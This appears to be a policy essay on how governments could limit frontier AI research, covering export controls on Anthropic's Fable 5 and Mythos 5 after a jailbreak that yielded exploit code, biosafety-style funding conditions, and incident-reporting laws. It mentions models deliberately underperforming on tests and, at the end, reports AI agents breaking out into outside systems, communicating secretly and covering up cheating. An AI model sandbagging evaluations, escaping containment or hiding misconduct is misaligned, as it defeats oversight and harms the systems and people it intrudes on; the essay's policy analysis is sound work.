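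Separating safety research from work that makes models more capable is just as difficult. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to contain some of both, and companies will know far more about them than a regulator will. It proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research. A company that secretly used the computing power set aside for this research to improve its models would then be sharing the improvements with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods because publication would reveal them. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it if the system works.

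A company could also evade minimum shares by selling computing power to an outside firm and buying back the training data the firm generates with it. The AI Futures Project would prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with broad access would also have to check that customers were genuine.

The nine-month rule comes closest to the UK's 14-day limit, because everyone can agree on the date when training ended. However, someone still has to decide whether a use of the model counts as AI research. For example, a newly trained model might fix a fault in a program that handles data for both customers and experiments. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing and safety research but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Amodei's proposal also exempts safety work, so regulators would again have to distinguish it from other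 AI research.

Under a ban based on ability, a developer may not know whether a model is forbidden until after training it. Sanders and Casar, for example, define superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as WLRN reported. US courts can also refuse to enforce a penal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A threshold measured by a test would give clearer notice, but the test might come too late to prevent the experiment, and a company could deliberately make its model perform badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks and testing it again.

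None of these definitions is as clear as a list of viruses. A practical law would probably need both a simple trigger, such as the age of a model or the share of computing power, and inspectors who can examine unclear cases.

### Objections to limits on research

Controls on the release of AI models can come too late. They would have in July, when some of the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were running on an unreleased model. This weakens the objection that governments should control release and leave research alone. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can experiment with dangerous compounds as long as regulators check a medicine before it reaches the public. But US drug regulators also review plans for human trials before they begin.

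Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that officials were more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an attack with it. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the rules required instead of competing on safety. That concern applies to most safety regulation, including rules that have worked well. Misuse is a more serious worry. The AI Futures Project concedes that a hostile government could manipulate risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and considers fixed shares of computing power safer because they apply equally to everyone. Clear legal standards and access to a court would also help, and US law would probably require both.

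It is also unclear whether a company could obey a shutdown order quickly. Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher at Harvard, told Mother Jones that there was no public sign of AI companies practising a shutdown the way offices hold fire drills.

Other critics argue that American limits would help China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slower American progress would also slow them down. If the group's estimates are right, the United States could probably delay on its own for a short time without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. According to Observer, Chinese officials suspect that American calls for a slowdown are an attempt to hold China back.

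Casar considers a slowdown too weak and responded to Amodei's November essay by repeating the call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws supported coordination between companies, calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

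Votes may be a bigger obstacle to a binding federal limit than the Constitution. President Trump opposes a slowdown and can veto a bill. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, which Wiblin considers achievable for AI. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

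## Can existing powers be turned on a private lab?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two AI models three days after a private company released them. Congress had not passed a law on licensing AI. Export controls exist mainly to keep militarily useful goods and know-how from foreign adversaries, and officials had never before used them to control access to an AI model.

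### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

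Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

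At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting two of its models "to any destination worldwide" or giving any "foreign person" access to them (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

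Two weeks later the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, according to a letter from Lutnick, the company had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments included computing power for joint research and earlier government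 access to important new models. The order had covered two finished models, but some of these commitments applied to models Anthropic had not yet built. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

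Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws. When it repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government had given it little to respond to. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a separate letter supporting the company.

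If Anthropic's comparison is right, the shutdown kept very little from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used another model. The government's best reply is that a small jailbreak may be an early sign of a larger one, and that Fable 5 had a much more dangerous model behind its safeguards. Nobody had reported a larger jailbreak by the time the controls ended.

### How a letter can require a licence

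Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, can send such a letter privately, and it takes effect immediately, without the months of rulemaking a general licensing rule would need. BIS had already used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

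The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials review applications "with a presumption of denial", so this licence requirement is close to a ban.
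- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because of the rule on deemed exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Giving controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, is legally an export to India. US permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5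 on June 26, but the controls on Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version of the same model, continued for four more days.

University scientists often avoid this problem because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts fundamental research. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that this exemption covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A company that keeps its methods secret usually cannot use it.

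No other department had to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process as licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler considered interagency review unnecessary. But the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* provides for a separate interagency process to identify emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked whether the Commerce Department followed that process and gave public notice, which Kessler did not answer by comparing the letters with licence applications.

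### Is using a model an export?

The order depended on treating remote use of a model as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule excluded merely potential access from the definition of a release. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the agency lacked it.

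The government could argue that access to a model can reveal the technology inside it, because a competitor with enough questions and answers can train an imitation. This method is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

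Lutnick also had to justify a worldwide restriction under a regulation about particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

The government's case is strongest for the model's weights. Sending them abroad would be an ordinary export of technology, and giving them to a foreign employee would probably be a deemed export. The case is much weaker for customers who only exchange messages with the model, who were most affected by the shutdown. The Supreme Court's requirement that Congress clearly authorise action on matters of great economic importance would weaken it further.

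No court had ruled on these arguments when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Act exempts export control decisions from ordinary court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show something more serious, such as a breach of the Constitution or an action clearly outside the statute. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which made the case much less urgent.

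### What the order left alone

The order controlled who could use a finished model but not which experiments Anthropic could run. The company's American employees could lawfully have kept studying Mythos 5, trained it further or used it to help build a successor, and Anthropic needed no permission to begin a new training run.

The restriction affected research only through the loss of foreign scientists. Frontier laboratories employ many of them, and losing them for two weeks could delay a project. A permanent restriction would do far more damage, because the companies would struggle to recruit abroad. But nationality is a poor way to identify dangerous research. An experiment that is lawful for a team of citizens would be unlawful for their colleague on a visa, and Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

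A company could also avoid this kind of order by keeping a model inside the United States and letting only citizens and permanent residents use it, because even its riskiest experiments would then involve no export.

### From voluntary review to de facto licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review that was not to be construed as a licensing requirement. The action against Anthropic gave companies a strong reason to volunteer. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not consider this process quite optimal. After OpenAI negotiated a wide release in July, he called the process "very productive", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The White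 House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

Officials have been fairly open about the threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, later said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

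Some lawyers and commentators therefore call the system de facto licensing. No statute requires a company to ask permission before releasing a model, but one that doesn't ask could suddenly lose its product. Conner (2026) used the term in the title of *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* and pointed out in October that the review framework was still unpublished.

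The main complaint is that nobody outside the government knows the standard. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal. The Cato Institute fears that a president could punish a company for its opinions and call it a security measure. That fear is harder to dismiss because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if Congress creates a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

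Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Officials also have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a description of a working jailbreak helps attackers. They could still publish how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. A scale written by developers needs outside scrutiny, but even an imperfect one would give a company some warning.

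### Chips and reports on training

Export controls on chips affect research earlier, by limiting how much computation a foreign laboratory can buy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, beginning with letters to Nvidia and AMD. These restrictions also change quickly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July the government agreed to allow sales again.

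Chip controls make large experiments more expensive, whether they are safe or dangerous. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, another design that met the US limits of its time. Developers can also rent chips in another country, which raises the same question about remote access as the Anthropic order. A US company needs no export licence to buy chips for a domestic data centre, so these controls barely restrict the American laboratories that build most frontier models.

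The 2023 executive order on AI applied to private laboratories. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industry and national defence, to require reports from companies that were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

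Under that duty, the government could have learned of an experiment before it began, which was not possible under the June letter. But the duty gave officials no power to stop the experiment, and many Republicans and companies considered even the reporting an overreach. It also would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, which by Kaplan's account used less computation than the general threshold. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a future president could try to restore the duty without a new law.

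### China's draft export list

China is also extending its export controls to AI. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies to be controlled, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

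The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore serve foreign users from its own servers, which Lutnick's letter prevented Anthropic from doing without a licence. A published list gives companies more warning than a private letter, although officials can still decide individual licences as they choose.

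Neither government's export controls select experiments by how dangerous they are to run. China's draft would let a company conduct a listed kind of research at home as long as it did not export the technology. It would also exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. US law has a similar exemption for published technology. Exempting published technology makes sense for export control, because a licence cannot make it secret again. But it can have a perverse effect on safety, since a company that keeps a dangerous method to itself remains subject to the controls, while one that has published it does not.

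## How far do funding conditions reach?

Funding conditions apply only to those who accept public money, while export controls apply to companies regardless of funding. But funding conditions can cover the experiment itself, which export controls mostly do not. US biologists have worked under such conditions since 1976. The latest version, from July 2026, bans federal funding for some experiments entirely, but those experiments can still be lawful in a privately funded laboratory.

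### How a condition works

A funding condition works much like a contract term. Before the award, the researcher attests in writing that the project follows the rules, and the institution certifies the application. Reviewers may examine the riskier proposals. Afterwards, an auditor can check whether the statements were true. An institution that broke the terms can lose the grant and sometimes its eligibility for later ones.

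A false statement can cost a funding recipient far more than the grant. Under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the US government, a court can award triple damages, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. The falsehood must be "material", which roughly means capable of influencing the decision to pay. President Trump's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requires agencies to make every recipient of life-science funding agree that compliance is material. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that such a label is relevant but not decisive, so the clause helps the government's case but does not guarantee that it would win.

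Conditions can also cover experiments that the agency doesn't pay for. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, has biosafety guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. They apply to all such work at any organisation that receives NIH support for this kind of research, and NIH (2002) reminded scientists that this included privately funded projects. Nova Southeastern University tells researchers that the guidelines reach this far because biosafety is not meaningful unless everyone at an institution observes it. Two laboratories may share a building and technicians, and a leak from a charity-funded experiment can infect people who work on a federally funded one. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, if an organisation breaches the guidelines, the agency can suspend or end an award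 for such research, or require its approval for every such project there.

Congress has used the same approach in civil rights law. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that Grove City College, a private college whose students received federal grants, had to obey the federal ban on sex discrimination only in its financial aid programme. Four years later Congress extended the ban to all the operations of a college that receives federal money.

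### The July 2026 policy

On July 28, 2026, NIH announced the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20. It covers every federal agency that funds life sciences, and its definition of a research institution includes companies.

The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To fall into this category, an experiment must be capable of serious harm to society, such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals or large losses in farming. It must also seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so. In general terms, these are:

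- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules)
- weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making an agent more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues an agent can infect
- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to an agent
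- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research training provider CITI Program explains that earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. This one can apply to any biological agent, so a scientist can't avoid it by choosing an unlisted virus, which often works under the select agent rules. But scientists now have to predict what an experiment might produce. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology complained that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The government still allows the development of "essential medical products" but doesn't define "essential".

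The project's lead scientist makes the first judgement and attests to it in writing. If the work could lead to one of the seven outcomes and cause serious harm, it can still get federal money after a review. The scientist and a committee at the institution must weigh its risks and benefits and plan changes to the experiment that will keep it out of the banned category. A plan to carry out the dangerous version carefully is not enough. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible, and the funding agency decides. The government calls this body an independent third party, although federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it.

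Most life-science projects will probably never reach the review body, because the lead scientist will attest that they fall outside both categories. The body may randomly audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. Even at that maximum, a false attestation would have about a three-in-four chance of escaping that year's random audit. Funding agencies also check proposals, but they depend on the scientist's description of the experiment.

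If a funded experiment unexpectedly seems to enter the banned category, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy may lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Agencies may also treat one scientist's violation as the employer's. A large medical school could lose far more than the $500,000 maximum fine for an organisation under the select agent rules, so it has a strong reason to supervise its staff. However, the policy does not require agencies to impose these penalties, and an agency might hesitate to impose one so severe.

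### When somebody else pays

Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must also look for dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that others pay for, and report it once a year to the agency that provides most of their life-science funding.

Suppose a charity pays a university virologist to make an unlisted virus spread more easily, and the university has federal grants for other biology. The university must identify the experiment and report it. But the ban covers only federal money, and the government encourages, but does not require, the university to have procedures for stopping such work. An annual report could arrive after the experiment has ended, and the public might never see it because agencies can treat these reports as confidential business information.

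If a biotechnology company with no federal money ran the same experiment, it would not have to report it under this policy. Such institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. The government adds that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future federal funding and contracts. That warning might influence a start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but it means little to a company with no such plans.

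The government acknowledges in the first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by US institutions would require further action by Congress. The gap may be large. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Much of that work is not gain-of-function research, and some private laboratories have federal grants, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much research the funding conditions don't cover.

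The policy also largely leaves out work done only on computers. A scientist may use federal money to develop software or design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The restrictions start when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out.

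### Fifty years of the same limit

The first NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, issued in June 1976, were also limited to the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, though officials expected others to adopt them (NIH, 1976). Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies had adopted them for the research they funded and that most companies had complied voluntarily.

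Congress considered going further, with bills that Johnson describes as ranging from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories. Two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached the floor. A 1980 bill would only have required researchers outside the guidelines to notify the government, but Congress did not act on it. By then many scientists thought the early fears had been exaggerated, and NIH was relaxing its own rules.

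Later policies covered different experiments but never fully extended to private money:

| Rule | Work with federal money | Other work at a funded institution | Institutions with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NIH guidelines, 1976 | Binding if NIH paid; other agencies followed | Not binding | Voluntary |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | No new money for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Voluntary pause | Voluntary pause |
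| Policy on dual-use and pandemic research, 2024 | Review before funding | Oversight encouraged | Not binding |
| Policy on high-risk research, 2026 | Ban or review | Must identify and report | Oversight encouraged |

During the 2014 pause, NIH's infectious disease institute wrote to 14 institutions about projects it thought had to stop. Scientists with other funding received only a request. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) reports that, under the 2024 policy, NIH encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee work without federal funding. The compulsory reports of 2026 therefore extend the government's reach. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had proposed a larger extension, in which Congress would apply the 2024 policy to privately funded research as well.

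The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to revise or replace it. Section 5 also gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research that receives no federal funding. If the government lacked the necessary powers, officials were to propose a law. Earlier policies had not covered this research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

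Officials missed the November 1, 2025 deadline, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Preparing Now for the Next Deadly Pandemic*, a commentary from a conservative think tank. In the July 2026 policy, the government promised only that a working group would "explore" regulation, legislation or other action on privately funded work. The rules for federally funded work were also more than ten months late, but they did appear. Agencies can change the terms of their own grants, but a rule for everyone else would need a statute, which Congress has declined to pass since the 1970s.

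NIH is replacing the guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend coverage from recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA to biological hazards in general. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), the new policy would still be a condition of an award and apply to institutions NIH supports.

### Public money for AI research

The US government has not published a comparable list of AI experiments that it refuses to fund. Its conditions for AI researchers mostly concern security and honesty. NIH rules, summarised in UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies*, require an institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support to certify that it runs a research security programme, which includes cybersecurity and export control training. Such a programme could help a university protect a dangerous model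 from theft, but it does not restrict which models the university trains. The European Union asks more about the research itself. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research fund, must complete an ethics self-assessment with a section on AI, and officials can add ethics requirements to the grant.

Governments can also set conditions on public computing time, which many university researchers rely on because they can't afford enough chips. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models, some of them donated by AI companies. The foundation selects projects from written applications, so it could ask for a safety plan or refuse a risky experiment.

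Frontier developers rarely need publicly funded computing power. The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, one of Europe's largest public AI machines, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would need about 17 months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. A run of 10^25 operations would take less than two months, but only if every other user stopped work. Larger public machines are planned, including one with 100,000 Nvidia chips that the US Department of Energy announced in October 2025. Access to it could be valuable even to some companies, but the largest developers could still avoid its conditions by using their own chips or renting others.

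Purchasing is more promising, because AI companies do want government customers. So far, purchasing conditions mostly concern the product. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. That July, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and told officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Neither rule requires a company to test a model before using it internally or to report an experiment.

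A purchasing condition could go further. Since August 2020, US agencies have generally been unable to sign contracts with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment in important systems, even if those systems are unrelated to the contract. Congress could similarly bar agencies from signing AI contracts with any developer that did not report its internal deployments. A president acting without Congress would have weaker legal authority to impose such a condition. When President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts blocked the rule because they doubted that purchasing law authorised it.

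The bigger problem is that some companies would lose little by refusing. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic make its models available for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. The company's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so the whole contract was worth less than 2% of that. The government was also using its purchasing power in this case to remove a developer's restrictions, which shows that funding conditions can reduce caution as well as increase it.

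### Conditions on speech

The US Constitution also limits what the government can demand in exchange for money. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. For research, that right is usually freedom of speech.

The government has wide freedom to decide what its programmes will pay for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule against abortion counselling in federally funded family planning projects. Clinics could still offer counselling through a separate programme funded with other money. But in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court had struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants. Under the ban, a station that got only 1% of its income from those grants could not broadcast an editorial,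 even with private money.

The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. The Court struck down the requirement for American organisations because it controlled what they said outside the funded programme. The Court accepted that a programme's boundary is not always clear, since officials could define almost any condition as part of the programme.

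Conditions on conduct are much safer legally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court unanimously upheld a law that took federal money from a whole university if one part, such as the law school, denied military recruiters equal access. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what schools did and left them free to criticise the military, and that Congress could have required access directly. This is probably the best precedent for research conditions that cover a whole institution. By the same reasoning, Congress can refuse money to a university that conducts a dangerous experiment if it can forbid the experiment directly.

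The main parts of the July 2026 policy would therefore probably survive a free speech challenge. The ban defines what federal money will buy. The duty to report privately funded work extends beyond the funded projects, but it requires the university to disclose facts about experiments, not to express an opinion. A rule that stopped the university from publishing those private results would be much harder to defend. In 1991, a federal district court struck down an NIH contract term that required Stanford University to get approval before publishing preliminary findings on an artificial heart, even though NIH was funding the project.

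Courts still enforce this limit when large research budgets are at stake. In September 2025 a federal district judge ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully in cutting about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard University, partly because it had used the money to pressure protected speech. The government appealed.

The same distinction would matter for AI contracts. The government can insist that a chatbot it buys for its own staff be politically neutral, because it is choosing a product. If it also required the company to change the public version's answers, the company could argue that the condition controlled speech outside the contract. A requirement to test every model for hacking ability before internal use would be easier to defend, since it mainly regulates how the company conducts its research.

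## What can a government find out about experiments inside a company?

Governments learn most of what they know about experiments inside AI companies from the companies themselves. A contract or a safety law can require a developer to report on its research, but officials can seldom check the report against the underlying data. This mattered in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into outside systems while companies were testing them. From August to October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

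### What the laws require companies to report

Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The law requires only a summary. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The public cannot read the summaries because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law.

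The Office of Emergency Services has no inspectors for this work and no express power under SB 53 to demand the full assessment. But the law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could seek a penalty if a lie were discovered.

A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model if someone is killed or injured, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under the text of the law at Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. These reports are confidential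 too, although the state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2027, the public will get a yearly report with anonymous totals.

From January 2027, New York will require companies to report an incident within 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the deadline also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A company therefore cannot wait until it finishes investigating. However, a faster report will usually contain less. New York asks for the same four items as California, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

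New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. The office could therefore ask for more detail later. The attorney general can take a developer to court, but private citizens cannot sue under the law.

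Illinois will go further in 2028, when its yearly audits begin. An auditor who sees internal records can catch omissions that an official reading a summary would miss. But the developer hires the auditor, so how much the audits reveal will depend heavily on the auditor's independence and on how much the developer shows them.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, including the computing power they used, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training data. The Commission can also evaluate a model, demand access to it or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. No American state has such an explicit power to examine a frontier model.

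For models with systemic risk, the EU also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The EU's main weakness is that its AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

### The escapes of summer 2026

AI agents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the United States in 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay sceptical of catastrophic predictions, accepts that the agents communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating.

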